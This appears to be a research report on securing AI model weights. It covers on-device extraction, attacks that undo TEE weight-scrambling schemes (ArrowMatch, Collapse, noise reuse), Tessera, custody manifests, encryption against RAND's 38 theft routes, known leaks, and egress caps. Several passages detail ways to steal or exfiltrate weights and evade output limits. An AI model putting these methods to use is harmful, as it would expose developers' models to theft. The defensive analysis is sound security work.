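A thief can sometimes use a model without extracting it. The tool *DEMISTIFY* finds the parts of an app that run its model and generates scripts to reuse them. It succeeded with 1,250 of 1,511 apps. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 papers, includes this work. Stronger encryption does not prevent this reuse, because the app decrypts the model as usual.

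In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), of the security company Skyld AI, took the model that Google's SafetyCore service uses to blur nude images in Android messages. The model was in an unencrypted file. With it, they could calculate small changes to an image that made the model misjudge it. They point out that encryption alone would not have stopped them, since someone with full control of the phone can capture a model as the app loads it.

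Encryption is still worth using on phones because it adds little delay and stops mass copying. Nayan and colleagues decrypted a 1 MB model on a Pixel 6 in 0.02 seconds. Copying unencrypted models from app packages is easy to automate, but extracting decrypted models from memory requires someone to get each app running first.

### Keeping only part of a model in a TEE

Many phones and PCs have a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the main processor, but it is often too slow or has too little memory for a whole language model. *TZ-LLM* (2025) proposes a way around these limits in TrustZone, the TEE in most phones. Other designs use the TEE only for the small calculations and multiply the large matrices on an ordinary GPU.

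The earliest designs of this kind kept a few important layers in the TEE and left the others readable. Ziqi Zhang and colleagues showed in *No Privacy Left Outside* (2024) that attackers could replace the hidden layers with layers from the public model the developer started from, then retrain the result. The researchers proposed keeping the public part outside the TEE and putting everything trained on private data into small additional pieces inside it.

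Newer designs scramble the weights before giving them to the GPU. For example, a small layer with the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3) turns the input (4, 5) into (13, 15). The TEE multiplies the first row by 3 and the second by 2, then swaps them. The GPU receives the rows (0, 6) and (6, 3) and calculates 30 and 39. The TEE swaps these results back and divides them by 3 and 2 to get 13 and 15. Unscrambling the results takes only two divisions, however long the rows are.

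The scrambled row (6, 3) is three times as long as (2, 1) but points in the same direction. If the public version of the model has the row (2.1, 0.9), which points in almost the same direction, the attacker can match the two. *Game of Arrows* (2025) exploited this with an attack called ArrowMatch, which worked on five published designs. After matching the rows, the attacker used answers from the original model to work out the rows' original lengths.

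The TEE could hide the directions by adding a completely random matrix to the weights and later subtracting its effect from the result. But as Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, calculating that effect would require multiplying the input by a matrix as large as the original. The TEE might as well do the original multiplication itself and not use the GPU. A practical mask therefore needs some structure that lets the TEE remove it with little computation, and attackers can look for that structure.

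### ArrowCloak and the replies to it

The team behind *Game of Arrows* also proposed a defense called ArrowCloak, which adds a different multiple of one secret row to each row of the matrix. In the small example, the secret row could be (2, 4), the sum of the two original rows:

- 3 × (2, 1) + 2 × (2, 4) = (10, 11)
- 2 × (0, 3) + 5 × (2, 4) = (10, 26)

For the input (4, 5), the GPU calculates 95 and 170. The TEE multiplies the secret row by the input to get 28. It subtracts 2 × 28 from the first result and 5 × 28 from the second, which leaves 39 and 30, and the same divisions as before give 13 and 15. Adding multiples of the secret row changes the directions of the rows, but the TEE has only one extra row to multiply.

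Liu, Ouyang and colleagues broke this defense in August 2026 in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. In a real matrix, hundreds of rows contain some of the same secret row, so its direction stands out. The researchers calculated that direction, removed it from every row and matched what was left against the public model. They needed no answers from the original model. For six combinations of model and task, they matched at least 99.92 percent of the rows correctly. The rebuilt classifiers gave the same answers as the originals for 94 to 99.5 percent of inputs, and the attack on one language model took less than 12 seconds.

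*Game of Arrows* had argued that breaking ArrowCloak was as hard as solving Learning with Errors, a problem cryptographers believe is very difficult. Liu and colleagues found that the argument ran in the wrong direction. The paper rewrote ArrowCloak to look like Learning with Errors, but a proof would have to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors.

A stronger version could use many secret rows, but the TEE would have to correct for all of them. The table gives the researchers' results for BERT-base, a small language model, classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The last column is a simple count of the multiplications needed for one of the model's 768-by-768 matrices.

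| Secret rows | Rebuilt model agrees with the original | Work for the TEE, relative to the original multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.3% |
| 64 | 95.5% | 17% |
| 128 | 90.0% | 33% |
| 256 | 74.4% | 67% |
| 512 | 48.1% | 133% |

With 512 secret rows, the rebuilt model does no better than guessing between two answers, but the TEE does more computation than if it had multiplied the original matrix itself.

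In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues showed that ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO, all presented at leading conferences in 2025, share a more general weakness. All three combine the same few operations: reordering, scaling, changing a few scattered weights, and adding a mask with a simple structure. One attack, Collapse, worked against all of them. Many designs regularly change the scrambling to make attacks harder, but Collapse compares the versions to find the mask. The researchers also designed a stronger method that mixes rows and columns, but they tested it only against Collapse in its existing form and do not claim it is secure in general.

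Some designs save time by preparing random noise in advance. The TEE adds the noise to the input and subtracts its known effect from the GPU's result. This is safe if the TEE uses new noise each time, but storing enough noise takes a lot of memory, so practical systems reuse combinations of a fixed set. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this reuse. The attacker sends inputs with a single nonzero number to see where the TEE moves each position. This lets the attacker recover the secret order layer by layer until all the weights are exposed.

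Designers keep adding steps. For example, *MirageNet* (2026) mixes decoys into the weights of image models and rescales the weights so that they no longer resemble public ones. Given the record so far, a new design of this type deserves little trust until other teams have tried to break it.

The direction-based attacks need a related public model, so they would be harder to use against a secret model that a company trained from scratch. The researchers tested them on models with at most about 1.5 billion parameters. But the attacks show that statistical matching can undo scrambling on real models, which makes the similar attack suggested earlier against CloakLM's shuffled memory more plausible.

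### Tessera

Scrambling is unnecessary if the accelerator can decrypt the weights itself. Naskar proposed this in *TESSERA* (April 2026) for small devices whose main processor and AI accelerator share memory, which makes the weights easy to steal. On an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, a board for robots and similar machines, Naskar used root access to find three loaded models in the shared memory and copied all their weights without exploiting any flaw.

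In Tessera, the shared memory contains only encrypted weights. A small circuit between the memory and the accelerator decrypts them:

1. The accelerator requests 64 bytes of weights.
2. While the memory fetches them, the circuit uses AES to turn the key and the memory address into 64 random-looking bytes.
3. The encrypted weights arrive, and the circuit combines them with these bytes by XOR to get the plaintext.
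4. The plaintext goes into the accelerator's on-chip memory, which the main processor cannot read.

AES needs only the address, so it can finish before the data arrives. On three test platforms, software AES took 4 to 17 nanoseconds, while the memory took 39 to 72. Only the XOR adds a delay, and Naskar calculates that the accelerator would keep about 98 percent of its memory speed. The developer encrypts the model's key for one device and one approved app. The circuit also erases the on-chip memory and the key whenever the accelerator switches to another program.

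Nobody has built a Tessera chip. Naskar measured the theft and the delays on real hardware but calculated the speed of the finished design. The paper estimates that the memory encryption in AMD and Intel processors would move up to 32 times as much data, because it would have to fetch a whole 4 KB page for every small request. This comparison is probably wrong, because those processors decrypt much smaller blocks as they read them, even though they let software choose which pages to encrypt.

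Naskar acknowledges that the design does not detect changes to the encrypted weights. Flipping one encrypted bit flips the same bit of the plaintext, so an attacker who can write to the memory could damage the model or change its answers.

The design may also leak weights indirectly, since it encrypts the weights but does not cover the results that pass from one layer to the next. If these results go through shared memory, an attacker with root access could record each layer's inputs and outputs and calculate the weights from them, much as in the composition attack described earlier. A finished chip would therefore have to keep these results on the chip or encrypt them too.

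### Weights on a customer's servers

Large models can also run on machines that their developers do not control. Banks and governments may want a model to run in their own data centers so that their documents never leave the building. In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released a draft standard for such cases, called the Weight Custody Manifest. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a company official described the standard's purpose as protecting the model from the customer.

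The manifest is a signed file that identifies the weights and lists the software and hardware that may decrypt them. The developer and a custodian both sign it, and the custodian runs the service that releases the key. This service checks the server's attestation much as in the confidential inference described earlier. The server must also renew its permission regularly, or else stop serving the model and erase the key.

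OPAQUE reports that it tested the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on servers with AMD and Intel processors. The public demonstration is much less informative because it runs as an ordinary program with made-up attestation data and a placeholder key. Its 91 automated tests cover the logic of the rules but not the cryptographic checks of the GPU.

The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, written by an OPAQUE executive, warns that approved software with an export function can still export the weights. It also notes that a program can report giving up a key without having erased it from memory. The customer's physical access is a bigger problem, because the TEE.fail attack required physical access and control of the server's software, and a customer who owns the building has both. Pogorelec explains that a valid signature cannot show whether an attacker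 has already extracted the signing key from the hardware.

A customer that runs the key service can release the key to itself, so the developer or an independent company should run the service instead. The customer then depends on whoever runs it to keep the model available.

### Where the comparison with films fails

A single leaked copy of a film or a model can supply everyone else, but millions of people own equipment that can play a film, and far fewer have the chance to leak a model. If each owner has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of copying the secret in a given year, a leak is almost certain with a million owners, while the chance with 20 data centers is about 0.2 percent. The real chance per data center could be much higher, since a valuable model attracts more capable attackers than a film does.

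A model also has a technical advantage over a film, because users need only its answers and the weights never have to leave the protected hardware. Viewers have to see a film, so they can always record the picture. Users could train another model on the answers, but that would give them an imitation, not the original weights.

The operators of a hosted model are known companies that have signed contracts and can be sued. Contracts deter leaks less if nobody can tell who leaked the weights, so a developer could put a different hidden mark in each customer's copy. A lawsuit would come too late to make the weights secret again, and would do little against a foreign intelligence agency that broke into the customer's data center.

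Models in phones, cars and robots are much closer to the case of films. The developer does not know most of the devices' owners, and an attacker can buy several devices and destroy some while looking for a method that works on the rest.

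## Which attackers encryption at rest and in transit still stops

Encryption at rest and in transit still stops attackers who steal a backup drive or tap a network cable, as long as the operator keeps the key somewhere else. Many attackers never reach a machine that holds decrypted weights, but encryption usually fails against anyone who controls the server that runs the model.

### Drive-level and application-level encryption

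How well encryption at rest protects data depends on what decrypts it. With drive-level encryption, the drive or the operating system decrypts data whenever someone reads it through the running system. If the 671 GB weight file is on a storage server with encrypted drives, a thief who pulls out the drives gets ciphertext, but an administrator who logs in and copies the file gets plaintext, because the server unlocked its drives when it started. A backup program also gets plaintext, so the backup needs its own encryption.

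With application-level encryption, the developer's software encrypts the file before sending it to the storage server, and only the serving program can request the key. The administrator and the backup program therefore copy only ciphertext, and any copies made from theirs are also ciphertext.

Cloud providers often encrypt stored files automatically, but this works much like drive-level encryption. The storage service decrypts a file for any request that the access rules allow. If a customer accidentally makes a storage bucket (a cloud folder) public, the service decrypts its files for strangers. Some services can require separate permission to use the encryption key, so that a stranger's request fails even if the bucket is public.

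RAND describes a mistake of this kind at Microsoft, which in 2023 exposed 38 TB of confidential data, including passwords and backups of employees' computers, through an access token that gave more permissions than intended. The storage service treated anyone with the token as an authorized user, so its automatic encryption would not have kept them out.

### What each attacker can still take

The table assumes flawless encryption software and a server without confidential computing. "Yes" means the measure prevents theft of the weights if the condition in the last column holds.

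| Attacker | Drive-level encryption | Application-level encryption | Encryption in transit | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief of a drive or backup | Yes | Yes | No | The stolen copy is encrypted and its key is elsewhere |
| Storage administrator without key access | No | Yes | No | The administrator cannot change who may use the key |
| Stranger who finds a misconfigured storage bucket | No | Yes | No | The bucket does not also contain the key |
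| Network eavesdropper | No | Only for the encrypted file | Yes | Encryption covers every link, and each end checks the other's identity |
| Holder of a stolen user credential | No | Sometimes | No | The credential opens the storage but not the key service or the serving server |
| Attacker using a flaw in the serving process | No | No | No | None, because the process has the plaintext |
| Host administrator | No | No | No | None while the model is loaded |
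| Cloud operator | No | Only for stored copies | No | The customer keeps the key away from the provider and runs the model elsewhere |
| Physical intruder | Only for stolen drives | Only for stolen drives | Only for network cables | The key service is in another place |

Instead of taking anything, a physical intruder can attach a device that records a password or runs commands the next time an employee uses the machine. RAND mentions a USB cable with a hidden chip that gives remote control of a computer and costs as little as $180. Because of such attacks, RAND considers encryption alone insufficient against someone with physical access.

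Encryption in transit matters most when weights leave a data center. Guo and Tomlinson note that developers now train models across several data centers, and that attackers can intercept traffic on the links between them or impersonate either end. Encryption doesn't protect weights sent to an impostor. In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued certificates proving the identity of websites, and created false ones. According to RAND, this exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of people in Iran.

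Thiergart and colleagues ask for much stronger protection at SL5. They want at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, in series, on each connection between sites, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. They also want physical protection for the most sensitive cables, even though the data in them is already encrypted. The draft leaves open whether any long-distance connection can be safe from the most capable states. That doubt applies to very few attackers, and properly configured encryption in transit is enough against ordinary criminals.

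### The 38 attack routes

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights and groups them into nine categories. The table sorts them by whether encryption at rest or in transit would block them. This classification is not RAND's, and some routes could reasonably go in a different column. A route counts as mostly blocked if it normally gives the attacker only stored or transmitted data, and as sometimes blocked if that depends on the circumstances.

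| Category | Routes | Mostly blocked | Sometimes blocked | Not blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 0 | 1 (exposed credentials) | 3 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 1 (less secure copies) | 1 (configuration errors) | 1 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
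| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | 1 (eavesdropping and wiretaps) | 0 | 2 |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | 0 | 4 (direct access, devices in other locations, armed break-in, military takeover) | 3 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 0 | 1 (vendors with access to information) | 2 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 38 | 2 | 7 | 29 |

Encryption at rest and in transit does not stop bribery or extortion, because the attacker can choose an employee who has access to the plaintext or the key. It can still stop a thief who finds a password in public code, because the thief cannot choose what the password opens, and it may open only the storage. Several other attacks target the encryption itself. For example, measuring a chip's power use or emissions is too slow for copying a large model but can recover a key.

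Encryption is more useful than 9 out of 38 suggests, because the routes are not equally common. RAND cites a database of more than 20,000 publicly reported data breaches in the United States. Almost 12 percent involved a physical element, such as a stolen device, and more than 11 percent were accidental disclosures by the organization itself. In one case, a thief took a laptop with personal data on 17.5 million veterans and serving members of the military. Encryption would probably have kept the thief from reading that data. However, these breaches mostly involved personal data, and someone looking for a valuable model is less likely to rely on chance opportunities.

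Attacks also often combine several routes. A thief might trick an employee into revealing a password, use it to reach a storage server and copy the weight file. Encryption doesn't prevent the first two steps, but the copied file is still ciphertext.

### Known leaks and breaches

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The first was Meta's LLaMA. Meta announced the model in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link on the internet forum 4chan that let anyone download the weights.

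The second was a model from the French company Mistral that appeared online in January 2024 under the name Miqu. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. The leaked weights had been compressed to a lower precision than the original.

Encryption at rest and in transit would not have prevented either leak, because both companies had deliberately given outsiders weights they could use. In the attacker table, those outsiders are closest to the host administrator. The companies could have prevented the leaks by hosting the models themselves and letting outsiders send only prompts, but then researchers could not have studied LLaMA's weights.

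Encrypted drives would also have been little help in the NHN Cloud breach of late 2026, in which malicious code was found on some hypervisors. The company had not reported any theft of weights.

Some companies have obtained part of a model's value without its weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six China-based AI companies of large-scale distillation of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Distillation means training a model on another model's answers. It is on RAND's list of routes, and encrypting the weights cannot stop it because the answers have to be readable.

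The small number of known weight thefts is weak evidence that few have happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of never became public. Companies may also keep breaches quiet. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that OpenAI did not inform the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it believed the attacker had acted alone.

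### Fewer machines to guard

Encryption also helps against attackers it cannot stop, because it leaves them fewer places to attack. Suppose a company keeps the 671 GB file on 20 storage and backup machines and runs the model on four servers. Without encryption, an attacker can take the weights from any of the 24 machines. With application-level encryption, the attacker has to break into one of the four servers or the key service, so the company can spend most of its security budget on those five targets.

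Those five are also easier to watch. A backup system reads large files every day, so an extra copy of the weights looks normal. A serving program that restarts once a month requests the key about once a month, so a second request in the same week, or one from an unfamiliar machine, is a clear warning.

Encryption protects the weights only if every copy is encrypted. RAND warns about old training checkpoints and temporary copies that researchers forget to delete. Its SL2 requires companies to prevent such copies or regularly search their networks for them. Its SL3 adds decoys, such as a fake weight file that triggers an alarm when someone opens it, although many experts consider decoys ineffective.

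Keeping the secret in one place makes the key service a more valuable target. Experts told RAND that some employees, such as those in legal departments, have emergency access to all of an organization's keys, and that some of these departments know little about technology and are easier to attack. RAND's SL5 rules out any alternative way to retrieve a key, so the operator has to accept that losing the key could mean losing the weights.

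### Getting the weights out

An attacker who can read the weights still has to get them out of the data center. IAPS lists three routes: the main network, the separate network for managing servers, and hidden channels. It considers weights unusually easy to defend because nobody can memorize terabytes of numbers or pass them on in conversation, the way an employee could with a research idea.

A model's size alone gives little protection on a fast connection. The 671 GB model is 5,368 gigabits, so copying it out takes about 1.5 hours at 1 gigabit per second and 6.2 days at 10 megabits per second. In a data center that serves many customers, a steady 10 megabits per second might not stand out from normal traffic.

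An egress limit slows the transfer. Guo and Tomlinson mention that some high-security AI data centers can limit the speed of their gateways to the outside. If software enforces the limit, an attacker who takes over the gateway may be able to remove it. RAND therefore requires hardware limits at SL4, such as a cable that cannot carry more data. All connections together may send out only a small part of the model's size per year, for example 5 percent. At SL3, RAND suggests less than 1 percent for servers where researchers can run any code.

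| Outgoing speed | All 671 GB | 4-bit version (336 GB) | A quarter of the 4-bit version (84 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 1.5 hours | 45 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 6.2 days | 3.1 days | 19 hours |
| 5% of the model per year (about 8.5 kilobits per second) | 20 years | 10 years | 2.5 years |
| 1% of the model per year (about 1.7 kilobits per second) | 100 years | 50 years | 12.5 years |

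Thiergart and colleagues use the same idea for SL5. Each group of servers with access to the weights is in a single building and has a physical cap on outgoing data. The cap still works if an attacker has defeated every other measure and nobody has noticed. The draft doesn't set a number for the cap, because the right limit depends on the model's size and how long the developer needs to keep it secret.

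### The cost of a low limit

The cap relies on the model being much larger than the output that has to leave the building, which is often untrue for a public service. If the example server generates 5,000 tokens per second, at about four bytes of text per token, it sends out 20 KB per second, or about 630 GB a year, which is almost the size of the model. A cap of 5 percent of the model's size per year would allow only about 270 tokens per second.

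This may explain why the experts RAND consulted disagreed so strongly about output limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously harm it. Both sides could be right about different uses, because a model used only for research inside the company can manage with little outgoing data, but a popular chatbot cannot.

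In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to save bandwidth. The servers can remove the model's hidden reasoning before sending an answer, or send a summary instead of the full results. The protected model could also send out only an experiment plan for less capable models outside to carry out. Larger transfers would have to go by encrypted physical media. They acknowledge that this might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. As a speculative alternative, they suggest reinforcement learning in which staff carry updates between sites once a day.

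An allowance can easily be too generous, even in RAND's own examples. RAND suggests letting each approved researcher take out 1 GB a month, with at most 50 accounts. A single researcher would need 56 years to remove the 671 GB model, but someone who controlled all 50 accounts could do it in a little over 13 months. Even one researcher could take 12 GB a year, well above 1 percent of the model. The operator therefore needs to limit the total taken out as well as the amount per person.

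RAND's SL5 sets the same limit of 50 GB a month on data leaving a completely isolated network. Several people have to approve each transfer, so at that level the protection comes mainly from their review rather than the limit.

### How thieves can get around a limit

A thief can shrink the model before sending it. Four bits per weight are often enough for decent performance, which halves the example model and would cut a model stored at two bytes per weight to a quarter of its size. RAND adds that a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities, though this is uncertain because the missing experts would probably make the model much worse. RAND advises operators to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size. Under that assumption, a limit of 5 percent a year allows only 3.4 GB a year, and sending 84 GB would take 25 years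 instead of 2.5.

A thief who already has an older version of the weights may need to send even less data. If later training changed only some of the weights, the thief can send just the differences.

Keeping the model at several sites can also weaken a limit that applies to each site separately. If ten data centers have the same model and each may send out 5 percent of it a year, an attacker who has broken into all ten can take a different tenth from each. The attacker then has the complete model in two years instead of 20.

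Slow theft requires attackers to stay hidden for a long time, but according to IAPS, Chinese state-sponsored hackers have remained undetected in critical US networks for months or even years. The strongest defense against slow theft may be that models become outdated. A model that takes ten years to steal will be long out of date, but one that takes six months may still be valuable. The limit therefore only has to delay the theft until the weights are no longer worth stealing.

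A limit also has to cover every way data can leave. A cap on the main network doesn't help if the management network has its own internet connection, or if someone can carry out a drive. Networks meant to be isolated can also connect to the internet by accident. Many secret government networks run software that constantly tries to contact the internet, to test whether the separation works. One expert told RAND that unintended connections occurred about 300 times a year on such networks.

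Even if a limit on outbound data lets only 5 percent of the model out per year, a thief could send out a 32-byte decryption key in about 0.03 seconds and use it on an encrypted backup stored outside the limit. The operator should keep encrypted copies behind the same limit, or encrypt outside backups with a different key that the servers running the model never receive.
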